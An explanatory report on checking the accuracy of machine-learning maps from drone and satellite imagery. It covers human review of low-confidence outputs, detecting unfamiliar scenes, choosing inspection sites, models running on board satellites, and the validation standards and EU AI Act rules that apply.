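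Damage assessment from drone images shows how much human work a model can still require. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) trained a network on six disasters and tested it on four others. Its F1 score, averaged over five damage classes, was 0.55, compared with 0.18 for random guessing. After two hurricanes in Florida in 2024, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the team inspected every output by hand before delivery. Building outlines that did not line up with the images cut performance by at least 39%, so staff had to shift them manually, which used up some of the time saved.

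Manzini and colleagues also trained 91 disaster workers to use the system, and only one of the workers' questions was about how well the model had done in tests. They mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing software and procedures. An operator therefore can't count on users to ask for the error rate.

### Letting people check the doubtful part

Most services cannot check every output. With selective prediction, also called abstention, the service accepts high-confidence outputs and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a network labels 10,000 tiles and gets 800 wrong, an error rate of 8%. Analysts have time to check 1,500 tiles. If the 1,500 tiles with the lowest confidence contain 480 of the errors and the analysts correct them all, the other 8,500 tiles still contain 320 errors, an error rate of 3.8%.

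If a shift makes the confidence uninformative, the 1,500 tiles are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so about 8% of them, or 120, are wrong. The analysts do the same work, but 680 errors remain among the accepted tiles, where the error rate is still 8%. A shift usually raises the error rate as well. If 2,000 tiles were wrong, the analysts would catch about 300, and 20% of the accepted tiles would be wrong.

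The analysts might notice a change, because 32% of the tiles they check are wrong in the first case and only 8% in the second. A sudden run of correct tiles in the queue is therefore a warning sign, but not a dependable one. In the third case 20% of the queue is wrong, which could pass for an ordinary bad week.

A safer rule is to also check some accepted tiles, chosen at random. Out of 200 accepted tiles, the analysts should find about 8 errors if the confidence works as expected, 16 if it has become uninformative, and 40 in the third case. The difference between 8 and 16 is large enough to notice in most rounds, and 40 is unmistakable. However, the analysts can then check 200 fewer doubtful tiles.

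The service also has to decide whether to check a fixed number of tiles or every tile below a confidence threshold. With a threshold, a shift in the data that lowers confidence everywhere can give analysts more tiles than they can check, and a shift that raises confidence can leave them with none to check even as errors increase.

### Finding scenes unlike the training data

A service can also examine the input directly, as SHRUG-FM does in part. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, propose a detector called TARDIS that leaves the original network unchanged and needs no labels from the new places:

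1. Run the network on a sample of its training images and on a sample of unlabelled images from the area of use, and record its internal activations for each.
2. Sort all the images into many small groups with similar activations.
3. Mark the unlabelled images in a group as unfamiliar if training images make up less than a set share of the group, such as 10%.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict these marks from the activations, and use it to score every new image.

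Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on 17 artificial shifts. In one, they trained the network on images of western Europe and then gave it images of eastern Europe. In another, they trained a building detector on images of a hurricane and then gave it images of an earthquake. They compared TARDIS with a classifier that was given the correct labels for which images were unfamiliar, and in 13 cases the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant.

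TARDIS's scores varied widely depending on which class was left out of training. The AUROC was a perfect 1.00 for sea and lakes but 0.56, barely better than chance, for highways. The ten results for left-out classes average 0.88, but the comparison with other methods lists 0.95 for TARDIS on the same kind of test. The simplest method in that comparison, which uses only the network's highest class probability, scored 0.90, so it is unclear whether TARDIS is better for new classes. The tests were also easier than real use in one way, because all the unlabelled images were unfamiliar, whereas a service receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images.

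Ekim and colleagues then applied the detector to a network that maps farm fields, using 1,200 random Sentinel-2 scenes from around the world. The detector mostly flagged deserts and polar regions. Scoring all of mainland Africa would take under four hours on one graphics processor. That estimate covers only the final classifier, so an operator must also allow time to compute the activations.

A network can map an unfamiliar scene correctly, as when it finds no fields in the Sahara, and it can be wrong about a familiar-looking landscape where farmers grow a different crop. TARDIS is probably most useful for deciding where to collect reference points before publishing a map, and for prompting a closer look when the share of flagged scenes jumps. It also needs regular updates with recent images.

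### Where to send a few inspectors

Checking a tile on a screen costs less than sending a drone or a field crew. In *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes*, Sharma and Motai (2026) asked where to send a drone that can visit only a few sites.

Five classifiers were trained on different random samples of the labelled pixels, and each pixel's uncertainty was measured as the share of classifier pairs that disagree about it. Five classifiers form ten pairs. If three label the pixel "maize", one "soybean" and one "grass", only the three maize pairs agree, so the uncertainty is 0.7. The software then totals the uncertainty in each area that the drone's camera could see from one position, picks the area with the highest total, sets the uncertainty of its pixels to zero and repeats. This procedure provably covers at least 63% as much uncertainty as the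 best choice of the same number of sites.

On seven test scenes, the error rate in the most uncertain tenth of the pixels was 2.6 to 7.9 times that of the whole scene. In the example with 10,000 tiles, the doubtful tiles had four times the average error rate, which is realistic for conditions like these. With 15 sites, the method covered up to 57% of all errors, and 1.7 to 18 times as many errors as choosing sites without regard to uncertainty. Simply picking the non-overlapping areas with the most uncertainty worked equally well.

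The advantage remained when Sharma and Motai kept blocks of land out of training, but disagreement then ranked errors less well. Before planning, they had to exclude land without reference labels, because disagreement peaked there and they couldn't tell whether the classifiers were wrong. An operator in a new region has no such labels and may send the drone to places the map was never meant to cover. The scenes came from aircraft and drones, and the main classifiers were based on decision trees, so the gains could differ for a deep network on satellite images.

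Sites chosen this way are good for finding errors, but they are not a probability sample, so an agency that wants to report accuracy also needs some randomly chosen sites.

### Models on board satellites

Satellites collect more data than their radio links can send down. Running a neural network on board lets a satellite send less, for example by discarding cloudy images or sending only the location of a ship. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* reviews 68 experiments with models for satellites, aircraft and drones. One network for Sentinel-2 images detects cloud with 92% accuracy and takes up 13 megabytes.

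Engineers shrink networks to fit the hardware, often by storing each weight with fewer bits. In one experiment, going from 32 bits to 8 cut the size of a network for recognising military vehicles on radar images from 6.6 to 1.7 megabytes and its accuracy from 98.8% to 97.8%. Such comparisons seldom include confidence scores, which compression could distort even if the labels stay the same. The review includes only one example of uncertainty estimation, so there is almost no evidence on whether this happens.

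The lack of uncertainty estimates is a bigger problem on board a satellite than on the ground. MARS can run five networks because each takes under 2 seconds per scene, while downloading the image takes about 130 seconds. But computing power and energy are scarce on a small satellite. Analysts also cannot review deleted images, so if a satellite discards an image of a flood because its network mistook muddy water for cloud, they will not find the mistake.

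An operator can limit this risk by having the satellite delete only images that the network classifies as cloudy with very high confidence, and send down a random sample of the rejected images, say 2%. If the satellite rejects 10,000 images a month, analysts get 200 to check. If 10 of those turn out to be clear, the satellite is probably deleting about 500 useful images a month, and the operator can raise the confidence threshold.

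### What standards and laws require

The most binding requirements in these examples come from contracts. The technical specifications for the Copernicus flood service require 70% accuracy, and its operators have to report how their results compare with that figure. MARS and Microsoft's damage maps have no comparable published threshold.

CEOS sets out how to validate a product but cannot require anyone to do so. Its working group on land products ranks validation in four stages. At stage 1, the producer has compared the product with reference data from a few places. Stage 3 requires statistically rigorous estimates that represent conditions worldwide, and stage 4 requires the producer to repeat them for each new version and as the product's time series grows. A service that retrains its network every few months would need stage 4, which few services could afford without a standing budget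 for reference data.

ISO 19157, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for geographic data quality, gives producers a common vocabulary for reporting completeness, logical consistency, and errors in position, theme and time. It sets no minimum levels, so a poor map can comply if its producer describes the faults correctly. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

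The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" systems to make them suitably accurate and robust throughout their life, state the accuracy in the instructions, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. It does not include environmental mapping as such, so a forest map or a methane alert would not normally count as high-risk. A damage map used to decide which streets rescuers search first could count. It is less clear whether the map would count if it only informed a coordinator who also had other sources.

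Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The date that applies is in the current consolidated text.

General liability law may apply even where no AI rule does. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026), a report on an exercise with a drone mapping system called CLARKE, warns that using the system without human oversight may amount to negligent misrepresentation. Emergency managers form their own expectations of its accuracy, and developers who never correct those expectations may be liable for the resulting harm. The report recommends a data manager who knows machine learning, because a quick glance at the map is not enough to tell that a new kind of disaster has made it less accurate.
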